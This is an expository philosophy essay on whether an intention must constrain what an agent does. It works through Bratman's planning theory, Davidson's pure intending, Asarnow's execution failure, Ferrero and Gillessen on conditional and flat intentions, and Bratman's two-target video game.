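# Must an intention constrain what an agent does?

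## What does it mean for an intention to constrain action?

In the philosophy of action, an intention is the state of having settled on doing something or bringing something about. A person who intends to move house has gone beyond wanting to move and, at least for now, has stopped wondering whether to. Most philosophers of action think that settling the question constrains her to some degree: she tends to do what she has settled on, she drops plans that would get in its way, and she has to start thinking about how to do it. It is harder to say whether a state could lack some or all of these effects and still be an intention. The answer depends a good deal on what the constraint consists in.

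In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Michael Bratman gives the example of being away for the weekend and intending to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. An imaginary traveller with the same plan has a future-directed intention on Friday, because she already intends to do something on Sunday. At six on Sunday, she stands in the street with her arm raised to stop a cab. The intention with which she is acting is an intention in action. Raising her arm is an intentional action, which is an event rather than a state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats these as three guises of one concept and describes the search for what unites them as the field's main task.

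Intending to do something and doing something intentionally can occur separately. Someone can intend to write a book review without having opened the book yet, or wave an arm intentionally without having planned to. People also do things intentionally that they never intended, as Bratman (1984) argued in *Two Faces of Intention* with the case of a marathon runner whose sneakers are a family heirloom. The runner knows that the race will wear them down and notices it happening as he runs. Bratman thinks that he wears them down intentionally, although he does not intend to.

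Brozzo rejects this division in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*. She argues that a separate notion of intention for the present is either superfluous or ambiguous, because an intention for the future can handle both planning and performance. If she is right, the traveller has a single intention from when she makes her plan on Friday to when she raises her arm on Sunday. Even so, the time in between is the best place to look for constraint, because once the traveller is hailing the cab, it is difficult to tell her intention's influence from the action itself. On Saturday she is doing nothing about the flight, so any effect of her intention must show up in what she thinks, arranges and turns down.

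### The planning theory

Bratman began by asking why anyone forms intentions for the future instead of waiting to decide at the time. His first answer is that deliberation takes time and effort, and an agent may have little of either to spare when the moment for action comes. His second is that people need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. The traveller's spouse, for example, has to know when to meet her at the airport. Bratman (1987) developed these answers in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* into the planning theory, which holds that intentions are parts of stable, partial plans that guide later reasoning and action.

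Settling a matter in advance is useful even when neither option is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of someone torn between a holiday in Daytona Beach and one in Poughkeepsie, who can take only one and may find them equally desirable. More deliberation will not help, and could go on indefinitely. Forming the intention to go to Daytona Beach ends the deliberation, so the person can move on to booking a hotel.

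The way the traveller fills in her plan illustrates the theory. On Friday, her plan is only to fly home on Sunday evening. Because she intends to fly, she has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport, so cab fares and bus times are now relevant to her in a way they were not before she decided to fly.

One option is the airport limousine, but it leaves in the afternoon, when she plans to see an old friend. That plan rules out the limousine before she has compared it with anything on price or comfort. Bratman calls this the filter of admissibility. A cab and a bus both pass the filter, because she could take either one after seeing her friend. Only then does she do what most people would recognise as deliberating, weighing speed and convenience against cost. Her ordinary desires and beliefs still guide this choice, but only among the options her earlier decisions left open.

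Suppose an agent decides to take a cab at six. When she sees that it is six, she will normally at least try to get one, without needing to decide again. A desire does not have this effect by itself. Most people who want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them will not go until they form the intention to.

None of this would work if the traveller reopened the question every hour. Prior intentions are "not irrevocable", in Bratman's words, but leaving them alone has to be the default, and he counts resistance to reconsideration as a defining feature of intention. On his account, if the traveller learns that the airport has closed, she has to think again, because she cannot rationally go on intending to do what she believes she cannot do. But she has no need to reconsider if she merely comes across one more reason for going home on Sunday.

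The interesting cases lie between these. Bratman describes a person who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, then finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected, or hears on the way about a string quartet playing the same night. Going to the theatre is still possible, but the case for it has weakened. If reconsidering would not change the person's choice, sticking to the plan loses nothing. If it would, the person would gain something by switching, but reconsidering takes time and may mean changing other plans made around the first one. When these burdens outweigh the gain, the person does better not to reconsider.

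Nobody can make that comparison every time, because deliberating about whether to deliberate would use up the resources that planning is supposed to save. People instead rely on habits that lead them to notice some changes and pass over others. Bratman judges a particular failure to reconsider by whether the habit behind it serves the person well enough over the long run.

This has a slightly odd consequence that is central to Bratman's view. It can be reasonable for the traveller to take the Sunday flight even though she would reasonably have chosen something else had she reconsidered. Taking it is reasonable partly because she had already decided to. So the intention itself affects what it is reasonable for her to do, in addition to the desires and beliefs that led to it. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) applies the idea to software, in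 a design where plans limit how much further reasoning a program has to do.

### Three kinds of constraint

"Constrain" has three meanings in this account, and much of the argument over whether intentions must constrain action depends on which one is used.

Conduct control is an intention's effect on action. Because the traveller intends to take a cab at six, she is disposed to take one when six o'clock comes.

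Deliberative constraint is the effect an intention has on an agent's thinking before she acts. The intention rules out conflicting options and raises the question of how to carry it out. If she intends to be out of town on Sunday night, for example, she rules out a dinner in town that night and has to consider how to get away.

A rational requirement is a standard, not an effect. If the traveller intends to fly and believes that she will miss the plane unless she now settles on taking a cab, but does not intend to take one, her attitudes do not fit together and she is open to criticism for it. Bratman makes two such demands on plans. They must be means-end coherent, so the agent must fill in the means as they are needed. They must also be strongly consistent, meaning that she could carry out everything she plans in a world where her beliefs are true.

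Deliberative constraint is easy to confuse with rational requirement because both concern means and conflicting options. Deliberative constraint describes how the traveller does think, whereas a rational requirement is a standard for how she ought to think, which applies to her even when she falls short of it.

Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons*, holds that the requirements that come with an intention are strict but relative. They govern how states of mind relate to one another, and they do not justify any one of those states on its own. Suppose a traveller intends to fly home on Sunday and believes she must take a cab to catch the flight, but does not intend to take the cab. Her mistake lies in the combination, and she can correct it either by planning on the cab or by giving up the flight. Broome rejects the alternative view that an intention simply gives the person who has it a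 reason to act, because she could then create a reason to do something just by deciding to do it. If flying home on Sunday were a bad idea on Thursday, deciding on Friday to do it would make it a better one, and might even give her enough reason to go. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping objection, and Broome takes it to be decisive.

Could any one of the three be missing while the others stay in place? The traveller can be made to serve for each.

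One way an intention might constrain action is by controlling conduct, which means disposing the agent to act when the time comes. Suppose a woman plans to fly on Sunday. On Saturday she orders a cab, turns down a dinner invitation because of the flight, and tells her spouse when she will land. At six on Sunday she looks at the clock and understands what it means, but has no tendency to get up. She has not forgotten the flight, and no stronger desire is keeping her in the room. Either of those would block a disposition to go, whereas she has no such disposition. Yet the plan has shaped her thinking for two days, and she would have been incoherent had she made no arrangements. One may doubt whether she really intended to fly, but the description does not contradict itself.

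An intention can instead fail to constrain deliberation. Here the traveller has decided to fly and will leave with her bag at six o'clock, but the decision has no effect on her planning between Friday and Sunday. She never wonders how to get to the airport, and when her friend proposes dinner at seven on Sunday, she accepts without noticing a clash. The rational requirement still applies, which is why her friend could reasonably complain. Small lapses of this kind are common, and anyone who has double-booked an evening has had an intention that failed to filter out a conflicting option. The traveller's case differs because her intention never filters out anything.

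Removing the rational requirement, by contrast, need not change anything about the traveller. She still looks for means, refuses the dinner and gets into the cab, as Bratman would expect. But if she had accepted the dinner too, she would have inconvenienced several people, and holding both intentions would not in itself have made her irrational.

Some philosophers believe that this is everybody's situation, though it may sound like the most far-fetched of the three. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the critics, hold that the supposed requirements are a "myth". On their view, accepting the dinner is wrong only because the traveller will miss either the meal or the plane, and she had reasons not to miss them. The inconsistency is not an extra fault. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) concedes that pragmatic benefits alone do not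 fully explain why the norms should hold in each particular case. He adds a further ground, which is that the norms track what it takes for a planning agent to govern herself. The dispute is still open, so we cannot assume that intentions bring rational requirements with them, still less that they must.

The three kinds of constraint can therefore be described separately, but in practice they depend heavily on one another. A traveller who is disposed to leave at six but has never thought about tickets or transport will not get far, and one who plans carefully but never acts will not leave at all. Resistance to reconsideration affects how long all three constraints last. If the traveller's intention disappeared whenever she thought about it, it would constrain her for only a few minutes at a time, and a spouse waiting at the airport could not rely on it.

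### Intentions that would not constrain

A non-constraining intention would be a state that counts as an intention but lacks some or all of these three kinds of constraint. The phrase is a working label, not an established philosophical term. The strong form would lack all three constraints, and each of the six weaker forms would lack one or two.

The strong form is hard to imagine. In it, the traveller has settled on flying home, but when Sunday evening comes she has no tendency to leave, she has spent the weekend planning as though she were staying, and nobody could fault her for how any of this fits together. It is unclear in what sense she has settled on the flight. The weaker forms are easier to imagine, as the variations on her weekend suggest, but defending one of them does not by itself defend the strong form.

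An intention can also constrain an agent without compelling her. If the traveller decides on Saturday to stay until Tuesday because her friend has fallen ill, she gives up an intention that had constrained her until then. Because of it, she had accepted no invitations and had looked at bus timetables. The philosopher Donald Davidson wrote that a present intention about the future is "like an interim report". It rests on how the agent sees things now, and if that view turns out to be wrong, she generally has no reason to act on the intention. Bratman finds the comparison misleading because it hides the pressure towards stability. But he and Davidson agree that intentions are open to revision, and the rational requirement allows for this, since an agent can meet it by dropping the end.

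Therefore, the fact that people change their minds, forget, and give in to temptation does not show that their intentions did not constrain them. A counterexample would be a person who still has the intention but completely lacks one of the three kinds of constraint.

"Must" is also ambiguous. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, a paper on a puzzle about forming intentions for the sake of a reward, separates metaphysical constraints on intention from rational ones. An attitude that fails to meet a metaphysical constraint is not an intention. An intention that fails to meet a rational constraint cannot be formed rationally, though a person might still acquire it in some other way, such as by hypnosis. The same distinction applies to what an intention does once someone has it. The idle decision that lets the traveller accept a seven o'clock dinner may not be an intention, or it may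 be an intention that she is managing badly. Only the first possibility would rule out an intention that does not constrain deliberation.

### The argument from functional role

The main reason for thinking that intentions must constrain action comes from comparing them with other mental states. The traveller may want to fly home on Sunday, predict that she will, or imagine doing so, and all of these states have the same subject matter as the intention. Anything that distinguishes the intention must therefore be something other than its subject matter, and the obvious candidate is its functional role, which is what it does in her thinking and conduct.

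Desire is the state most similar to intention. Bratman notes that he can rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish his paper today, while knowing that there is no time for both, but that it would be irrational to intend both. Even a very strong desire leaves open what to do in a way that an intention does not.

The marathon runner also shows how an intention differs from a prediction. He fully expects to wear down his sneakers, but he gives no thought to how he might do it and does not adjust his running to make sure it happens. He also plans to reach the track by nine, and because of that plan he looks for a route and follows it on the morning of the race. He wants neither outcome for its own sake, so that cannot be what distinguishes the plan from the expectation. They differ in the part each plays in his thinking and action.

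Imagination is even less like intention. The traveller can imagine the Sunday flight in complete detail and then imagine the dinner in town without any conflict between the two.

A value judgment may look like a better rival to intention, since a firm opinion about what is best might also end deliberation. Holton (2009), in the lecture notes *Bratman on Intention*, asks students why such a judgment would not do. One answer is that a person who thinks Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie equally good has no judgment in favour of either, but can still settle on one and book the hotel.

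According to this argument, an intention differs from a desire or a prediction only in its role, which is to control conduct and shape deliberation under requirements of consistency and coherence. A state with none of these features is therefore not an intention, whatever the person calls it. Bratman reasons this way about a video game player who shoots at two targets, knowing that she cannot hit both. He denies that she intends to hit either, because an intention to hit one would have to constrain her other intentions.

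How much the argument proves depends on how one describes the role. One can describe it through dispositions, meaning what the state tends to bring about, or through norms. Yaffe (2022), in *What is an intention?*, takes the dominant view among philosophers to be that intentions are mental representations of future states, governed by distinctive norms of rationality. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Bratman's later essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, similarly reads him as holding that the requirements are constitutive of what plans are. But a state can fall under a norm without complying with it, since a person whose plans conflict still has plans. If falling under the norms makes a state an intention, then the rational requirement is essential, but a particular intention might lack both conduct control and deliberative constraint, though its owner would be handling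 it very badly. If the dispositions make it an intention, the result is nearly the reverse. Bratman speaks of a network of regularities *and* norms, and does not say how much of the network a single state could lose and still be an intention.

The argument also risks being settled by definition. Schmitz and Gollwitzer remark in *Introduction* that the limits on how well intentions control behaviour will vary with what one counts as an intention. If the definition of intention includes control, every intention will control something, but we learn nothing about people from that.

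The most serious weakness is that the role may be typical of intentions without being essential to each of them. Bratman's wording allows for this, since he says that prior intentions "normally" control conduct and that a person who has settled on something will "normally" be disposed not to reconsider it. In a note to the 1984 paper, he says he expects the regularities connecting intentions with other states to hold only other things being equal. A smoke alarm with a flat battery detects no smoke but is still a smoke alarm, because it belongs to a kind of thing that people make for detecting smoke. Similarly, intentions as a kind might be defined by the role they normally play, even if a particular intention fails to play it. The comparison of intending with wanting, predicting and imagining supports a claim about the kind, but extending that claim to every intention requires a further premise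 that the comparison does not supply.

A defender of the argument can reply that we can identify an alarm by something other than its performance, since somebody designed it and it came off a production line with thousands that work. For an intention, the most likely equivalent is its origin. The traveller considered whether to fly on Sunday and reached a conclusion, and her present state is the result. Suppose that nothing followed from that state. One philosopher will say that she decided but the decision had no effect, while another will say that she only thought she had decided. The functional role cannot settle this disagreement, because they disagree about whether a state has to play the role every time.

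The weaker forms can rest on more than origin. A traveller who feels no urge to leave at six, but who ordered the cab and turned down a dinner invitation, clearly differs from someone who only hoped to fly. She planned her weekend around the trip, and the planning theory distinguishes an intention from a wish by this kind of planning.

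## Is an intention that is never carried out an intention that does not constrain?

The traveller who watches the clock reach six and has no tendency to move is an invented case. Real intentions that are never carried out are easy to find, because people forget what they meant to do, are prevented from doing it, or drop the plan. These cases look like evidence that an intention need not constrain anyone.

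Dropped intentions are the easiest case, because a traveller who decides to stay until Tuesday no longer intends to fly on Sunday. In *Conditional Intentions*, Ferrero (2009) points out that an agent can meet all of an intention's requirements until she revokes it. He counts this as a kind of success, even though she never does the intended act.

To deal with the other two, we need the idea of a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. A thing can have a disposition for years without showing it. A wine glass wrapped in newspaper in a crate is still fragile. Sometimes a disposition fails to show even when the right circumstances seem to arrive. If somebody drops the glass onto a pillow, the pillow masks its fragility, so the glass stays fragile but does not break. Philosophers also discuss a stranger case, called finking, in which the circumstances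 that should trigger the disposition remove it instead. Their example is a glass with a guardian angel who would toughen it the moment someone dropped it.

If conduct control is a disposition to act when the time comes, an intention can have it in full without ever leading to action. Suppose the hotel lift jams just before six with the traveller inside. She is still disposed to take a cab if she can, but the jam prevents her. Asarnow, in *On Not Getting Out of Bed*, mentions patients who are unsure whether they are paralysed, and who confirm it by intending to move a limb and failing. They fail because of a problem elsewhere in the body, not a defect in their intentions.

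Forgetting can mean two things. The traveller may be absorbed in a film at six, and then her phone reminds her of the flight. If she leaves without reconsidering whether to go, she had the disposition all along, but its trigger, which includes noticing the time, was missing. If the reminder makes her wonder whether to fly at all, she has probably lost the intention, and her case should be grouped with changes of mind.

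Even if someone can be disposed to act and still do nothing, there could be evidence against the claim that intentions dispose people to act, because a disposition has consequences for what would happen in other circumstances. Someone who repeatedly drops a glass on a stone floor, with no pillow or angel about, and sees it bounce each time should stop calling it fragile. The equivalent counterexample for intentions would be the invented traveller at six, who has no tendency to move although nothing is holding her back.

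### Pure intending

Davidson's essay *Intending* (1978) describes a man who intends to build a squirrel house. He may never have deliberated about it, and he may never do anything towards building it. Davidson called this pure intending. He had earlier hoped to explain intention through the actions people do for reasons, but he concluded from this case that such an explanation was incomplete, because the man can have the intention without acting on it.

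The dispositional reply accounts for the man's failure to build, since he might intend to build in August and die in June. His thinking is harder to account for, because he has not looked at plans or priced any timber. Ferrero calls conditional intentions "practically idle" when the agent does not yet need to prepare, guard against threats to the plan, or fit it in with other plans. The phrase also suits the man's intention. The usual requirements still apply to the man, and he meets them without effort.

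An idle intention can look the same as no intention until something conflicts with it. Suppose the man's wife proposes giving away the saw. If he objects that he will need it for the squirrel house, his intention was constraining him all along, but nothing had tested it. Now suppose a second man gives away the saw, sells the timber and promises every free weekend to other people, without noticing a conflict. He seems to have little more than a fond idea of building a squirrel house. Davidson's description fits both men because it covers only what they do, but whether an intention constrains someone also depends on what he would do if something conflicted with it.

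Devlin Russell (2018) argues in *Intention as Action under Development* that an intention is an action at an early stage of development, rather than a mental state that later produces one. An intention is to the mature action what a tadpole is to a frog. The comparison is meant to help with three difficult cases, in which the agent is merely preparing, has taken no steps, or intends something impossible. Tadpoles would puzzle us too if we thought every frog had to have legs. On this view, the man with the squirrel house has an immature action under way, and his having taken no steps shows only how immature it is.

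If Russell is right, conduct control cannot be a relation between a state of mind and a later action, because an intention is not a separate state. But his view leaves a similar requirement, that an intention must tend to develop into an action. A tadpole is a young frog rather than a small fish because of what it is growing into, even though most tadpoles die first. Likewise, an intention with no tendency to develop would not be an immature action. The comparison is weakest for pure intending, where it is most needed, because we can observe a tadpole directly, whereas the only sign of the man's immature action is how he would respond if someone tried to take his saw. A defender of mental states will say that Russell has only renamed the disposition.

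Like *Intention as Action under Development*, *Disjunctivism about Intending* tries to do without a state of intending. It also rejects an alternative inspired by the philosopher Michael Thompson. It proposes that someone who acts with an intention to do something is either doing it intentionally or failing at it in a particular way, and that the two cases share no state of intention. This accounts only for acting with an intention, so it would need an addition to cover the man with the squirrel house, who has not acted.

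### Staying in bed

Asarnow describes a person who wakes up late, decides to get up now, lies there for a while out of laziness, and then gets up. In his description, the whole time she lies there she intends to get up now, believes that she intends it, and is able to get up. He calls this execution failure. It differs from procrastination, where the person intends to get up at some point in the next half hour, from absent-mindedness, where she loses track of her intention, and from a change of mind. This case comes much closer to the counterexample than the jammed lift did, because the time to act has come and she could act.

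Broome thinks execution failure is impossible. He argues that an intention to get on a bus is a disposition to get on it, and that anyone disposed to do something does it unless something prevents her. If someone does not get on, and nothing prevents her, she did not intend to. By the same reasoning, the person in bed only believes that she intends to get up.

Asarnow replies that the pillow is a counterexample to the premise about dispositions, because it keeps the glass from breaking without making it any less fragile. Similarly, a strong desire to stay in bed can mask the disposition to get up. Someone could defend Broome by insisting that only things outside an object can mask its dispositions, which would allow the pillow to mask the glass's fragility but exclude the desire, since it is part of the person. Or one could follow the philosopher David Lewis and describe the trigger more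 exactly, so that a fragile glass is disposed to break only when it falls from a certain height onto a surface of a certain hardness. But then the trigger for an intention should presumably include the absence of strong conflicting desires, so staying in bed because of such a desire would not show that the intention was missing.

Broome's two premises are also hard to reconcile. The usual reason for thinking that intentions are dispositions is that all motivating states, including desires, are dispositions. Yet a person can want to order seltzer and want to order coffee when she can order only one. If both desires are dispositions, and dispositions always show themselves when the agent is able to act, she would have to order both. Broome could say that intentions are dispositions but desires are not. Asarnow argues that nobody could then have two conflicting intentions, whereas most philosophers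 think that people can and that they are irrational when they do.

The argument depends on what counts as being prevented from acting. Asarnow takes Broome to mean that a person is not prevented if she is able to act. If a strong desire could count as preventing her, the premise about dispositions would be easier to defend, but the argument would no longer show that the person in bed lacks the intention.

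One could also deny the case by saying that she was not able to get up, since she would have done so if she could. Asarnow answers with the example of a driver who decides to pull away from a stop sign, sees a dog in the road, and gives up her intention before the car moves. The driver was able to pull away the whole time. So someone can intend to do something now, be able to do it, and still not do it.

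These replies show that the arguments against execution failure are weak. The positive case for it rests mostly on what lying in bed feels like, and on how many philosophers recognise the experience. That evidence is decent but not conclusive, because an intention to get up very soon, renewed every couple of minutes, might feel much the same.

Suppose that execution failure does happen. On the masking account, the person's intention still disposes her to get up, but a stronger desire to stay in bed temporarily defeats this conduct control. When the desire weakens, she gets up without having to decide again, as we would expect if the disposition had been there throughout. She is like the earlier smoke alarm with a towel over it, while a non-constraining intention would be like the alarm with a flat battery. For her intention to be non-constraining, she would have to stay in bed even without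 the desire to stay there or anything else holding her back. But then nothing would be masking a disposition to get up, and we would lose the best reason for saying that she still intends to.

The rational requirement seems to apply as well. Asarnow describes the person as under pressure either to get up or to give up the intention and enjoy her laziness. He is puzzled about which requirement she breaks. She has kept her intention, and it matches her view of what she ought to do. She thinks of getting up as something she can just do, so she has not failed to intend any means to it. She wants to stay in bed but does not intend to, and people have desires that conflict with their intentions all the time.

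One could simply say that rationality requires people to do what they intend when they can. But many philosophers accept mentalism, the view that whether someone is rational depends only on facts about her mind, and whether she has left the bed is a fact about the rest of her body. Asarnow considers six ways for mentalists to explain what is wrong with her, and finds none of them compelling:

- Her intention conflicts with a dominant desire. Many philosophers doubt that desires are subject to requirements of this kind at all.
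- She also has an intention to stay in bed. Some people may, but nothing shows that all of them do.
- She has not willed herself to get up. This depends on the disputed theory that every bodily action involves a separate mental act of willing.
- She does not believe that she is getting up or trying to, as a requirement adapted from Garrett Cullity would have it. A false belief that she was trying would then clear her of the practical fault.
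- She lacks a special kind of intention that a person has only when she is actually doing the act. Even if there is such a state, the explanation also mentions what she is able to do, which depends partly on her surroundings.
- Her intention is not functioning properly. This may be true without explaining much, and an intention's function may include sending signals down the nerves, which is not clearly a fact about the mind.

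*On the Normativity of Intentions* agrees that something has gone wrong in more than a causal sense when a person does not do what she intended. It discusses the view that she is to blame only if the balance of reasons favoured the act. On that view, the person in bed is at fault if she had good reason to be up, and her intention to get up is irrelevant. Anyone who accepts this doubts the rational force of intentions in general, and the example of staying in bed gives that doubt no particular support.

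### Flat intentions

Treating intentions as dispositions raises the awkward question of whether the traveller's intention to leave for the airport at six disposes her to leave even in a hurricane. Gillessen (2017), in *Reasoning with Unconditional Intention*, discusses Schmidt, who intends to go to the theatre at seven. Schmidt attaches no conditions to this intention, so Gillessen calls it flat. Nobody supposes that Schmidt intends to go even if an earthquake has devastated the city. But it is hard to see what a flat intention to go could be, other than an intention to go in any circumstances.

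Ferrero answers that ordinary intentions are hardly ever flat. He separates external conditions from internal ones. An external condition affects whether someone will form an intention, as when a person predicts that she will decide to go to a party if the hosts invite her. An internal condition is part of what she already intends. It is enabling if the act would be impossible without it, and restrictive if it limits the circumstances in which she means to act even though she could act in others. In Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, the abandoned Donna Elvira sings that she will tear Giovanni's heart out if she finds him and if he does not come back to her. Finding him is an enabling condition, and his staying away is a restrictive one.

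People leave most of these conditions unspoken, and Ferrero calls the full set the deep structure of an intention. Since nobody could list them all, he includes a general proviso that the act be advisable, which the agent is prepared to spell out when asked about a particular circumstance, such as an earthquake. Schmidt therefore never intended to go to the theatre in the event of an earthquake.

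A proviso like that could easily cancel the intention. If Schmidt intends to go only if he still feels like it at seven, he has hardly settled anything. Ferrero recognizes this danger and denies that "unless I change my mind" can be a restrictive condition at all. Someone who says it to excuse herself in advance from sticking to the plan undermines the intention she claims to have, but someone who says it as a warning that she is fickle still has the intention.

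Gillessen's *Flat intentions* (2017) instead accepts that a flat intention disposes Schmidt to do foolish things, including going to the theatre after an earthquake. But the disposition is only pro tanto, so it counts towards his going but can be outweighed by other tendencies. One such tendency is a reasonable habit of reconsidering. When the ground shakes, Schmidt thinks again and drops the plan, so the disposition never results in anything crazy. This resembles the glass with the guardian angel more than the glass on the pillow, since the event that would have made going foolish also removes the intention to go.

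A flat intention commits an agent to some conditional intentions, but it is not a resolve to act no matter what. If it were, Gillessen argues, Schmidt could rationally move from intending to go to intending to go if an earthquake has devastated the city, and he cannot. Some other moves of this form are rational. A saleswoman driving to San Francisco, who has picked Highway 101 over Interstate 280 for no particular reason, can sensibly say yes when a hitchhiker asks whether she intends to take it even if it rains.

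In *Reply to Ferrero*, Kirk Ludwig gives two further reasons for keeping background conditions out of what a person intends. He imagines intending to retire next year because he will have enough money, and then retiring without knowing that his savings bank has just failed. If having enough money were part of what he intended, he would not have retired intentionally, but it seems plain that he did. He also imagines standing in a shop with strawberry gelato on his list, unable to remember why it is there but still knowing what he intends to buy. Ludwig does not call these objections decisive, but they suggest that an assumption can support an intention without being part of its content.

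On both Ferrero's and Gillessen's accounts, Schmidt stays away from the theatre after the earthquake. The accounts differ if he is too dazed to reconsider and walks there out of momentum. On the flat view, he is foolishly doing what he intended. On the conditional view, he has misapplied his plan, which did not include going in those circumstances. His intention constrained him on both views, which differ only on how far the constraint extended.

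### When the condition never obtains

Ludwig's example of an openly conditional intention is the intention to run for office if the incumbent does not. Suppose a councillor decides in January to run for mayor on that condition. The incumbent enters the race in June, on the last possible day, so the councillor never runs. What did her intention constrain between January and June?

Ludwig says someone in her position does not yet register, raise money or campaign, as she would if she intended to run outright. But she has to find out whether the incumbent is running, or at least make sure she will hear. Ferrero adds that she must take whatever means she believes necessary to be ready if the condition is met. If a candidate needs signatures that take three months to collect, she cannot wait until June to start. She also has to turn down a job abroad that begins in the summer, because taking it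 would make running impossible.

She can also intend to keep her council seat if the incumbent does run. The two plans are compatible as long as preparing for one does not undermine the other. But if nobody may stand for both offices, and she has to declare for the council in May, before she knows what the incumbent will do, she has to give up one plan or give it lower priority.

She may even try to talk the incumbent into running again. Ferrero finds nothing inconsistent in this. His example is Masetto, another character in the opera, who intends to beat Don Giovanni if he tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée. Masetto would much prefer that Don Giovanni never tried, and can do his best to prevent it while staying ready to fight. The councillor has less freedom over the enabling conditions. If she deliberately made herself ineligible for office, she would be abandoning her intention.

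A conditional intention therefore differs from a conditional command, at least if Ferrero is right to read the philosopher Dorothy Edgington as holding that nothing has been commanded until the condition is met. The councillor's intention is in force from January. It disposes her to run if the incumbent does not, but that condition is never met, just as nobody ever drops the glass in the crate.

Ludwig and Ferrero disagree about what becomes of the intention in June. Ludwig counts it as satisfied, because its condition was not met. Ferrero objects that carrying out an intention is an achievement, and the councillor achieved nothing when someone else entered the race. He says the intention has become moot and she has to think again about what to do. Ferrero's view seems closer to how she would describe it herself, since few people would say they had carried out a plan to run for mayor by not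 running. But whichever of them is right, the intention had already constrained her in March, when she turned down the job abroad.

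## Can an agent intend something while unsure of doing it, or while pursuing a rival plan?

The councillor could plan both to run for mayor and to keep her council seat, because the two plans applied in different circumstances. But people also pursue plans that conflict outright, and they settle on doing things they doubt they will do. Neither looks foolish, yet both seem to violate Bratman's demand that an agent's plans be consistent with one another and with her beliefs. Either these people do not really intend what they are pursuing, or intentions do not have to be as consistent as Bratman requires.

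### Two targets, one hit

Bratman's video game example has three versions. In the first, a player steers a missile towards a target. The game is hard and she doubts that she will succeed, but she is skilled, and she hits the target in just the way she was trying to. In the second, she plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits one target but misses the other. In the third, the games are linked, and she knows it. If she is about to hit both targets at the same moment, the machines shut down, so she can hit either one but not both. She gets a reward for hitting either.

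We can use invented numbers to illustrate why she should shoot at both. Suppose she has a 40% chance of hitting a target if she concentrates on it alone, and a 30% chance at each if she divides her attention, with the risk of a shutdown already counted. Because she cannot hit both, we can add the two chances, so she has a 60% chance of a reward if she tries for both and a 40% chance if she picks one. With a reward of £10, trying for both is worth £2 more per game on average. It would remain the better policy as long as her chance at each target when trying for both stayed above 20%.

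Suppose she hits target 1. Bratman thinks she hits it intentionally. She wanted to hit it, adjusted her aim by watching it, succeeded through skill, and stopped because she saw that she had hit it. According to what he calls the Simple View, anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it, so she must have intended to hit target 1. But she was trying just as hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and doubts, so she must have intended to hit that too. If her beliefs are true, she cannot carry out both intentions, and it would be irrational to have both. Yet her strategy was sensible. Bratman concludes that she intended to hit neither target and that the Simple View is false.

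A defender of the Simple View might say that she intended only to hit one of the two targets, and that this is all she did intentionally. Bratman agrees that this would be true of some players, such as someone with a single gun who can aim only at the general area where the two targets stand. If that player hits target 1, she intentionally hits one of the targets but does not intentionally hit target 1. The player with two missiles, however, guides each one towards its own target. Another defence is that the consistency demand covers only intentions for the future. Bratman replies that the games may be part of her plan for the day, and that nobody allows beliefs about the present to be less consistent than beliefs about the future.

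Bratman leaves open what the player does intend. She may intend to try to hit each target, for example, or to hit one of the two. In carrying out such an intention, she can hit target 1 intentionally without intending to hit it. The marathon runner likewise wears down his sneakers intentionally without intending to. Bratman calls the state that guides each of the player's attempts a guiding desire. It directs what she does but is not subject to the demands on intention.

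The player's desire to hit target 1 moves her hand and makes her work out how to aim, much as an intention would. Bratman quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and admits that something similar seems even more clearly true of intending. But he argues that the desire is not an intention, because it leaves her free to go after target 2, which an intention to hit target 1 would not.

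That makes the game less decisive than it first appears. Everyone can agree that the player has a state that controls her conduct and leads her to look for means, but does not exclude a rival plan. Whether to call that state an intention depends on whether intentions must exclude their rivals. Bratman argues that they must, because people use intentions to coordinate, but that reason comes from the planning theory, not from the game.

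### Intending both

The philosopher Hugh McCann disagreed, holding that the player can rationally intend to hit each target. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, collects three arguments for this position. The first is that trying to do something implies intending to do it, and she can rationally try to hit each target. The second is that intending something is just having it as a settled goal, and she can rationally have each target as a goal. The third relies on the Simple View, which holds that doing something intentionally requires intending to do it. Whichever target she hits, she hits it intentionally and rationally, so she must have rationally intended to hit it.

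The last argument reverses Bratman's, and it will appeal only to someone who is surer of the Simple View than of the consistency demand. The argument from trying assumes what Bratman denies, since he thinks the player can intend to try without intending to succeed. The argument from settled goals is harder to resist. The player has decided to go after target 1, and she corrects her aim whenever the missile drifts. A planning theorist has to say that she has settled on trying to hit the target but not on hitting it, which is a subtle distinction to draw about someone who would not be satisfied with merely having tried.

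Núñez does not decide between the two sides, but he offers people who accept the arguments a consistency norm they can keep. The usual norm, which he calls End Consistency, forbids an agent to intend two ends if she believes that achieving one would prevent the other. His alternative, End-Intention Consistency, forbids her to intend an end if she believes that intending it would itself prevent another end she intends.

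Núñez models the idea on a refinement that philosophers had already made to the demand about means. In an example Núñez takes from Broome, someone intends to fly to Venice tomorrow and has to wake at six to do it. A neighbour's donkey wakes her at six every morning. She doesn't need to intend to wake up in order to make the trip, even though she does need to wake up, so she is not incoherent if she lacks that intention. Núñez treats conflicting ends the same way, by asking what the agent believes her intention would do.

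In the video game, aiming at target 2 cuts the player's chance of hitting target 1 from 40% to 30%. She could still hit target 1, so she can intend to hit both without breaking the new norm. Now suppose target 1 is so easy that she is sure to hit it if she intends to. She would then believe that intending to hit target 1 guarantees missing target 2. Intending to hit both would sabotage one of her own aims, which the new norm forbids.

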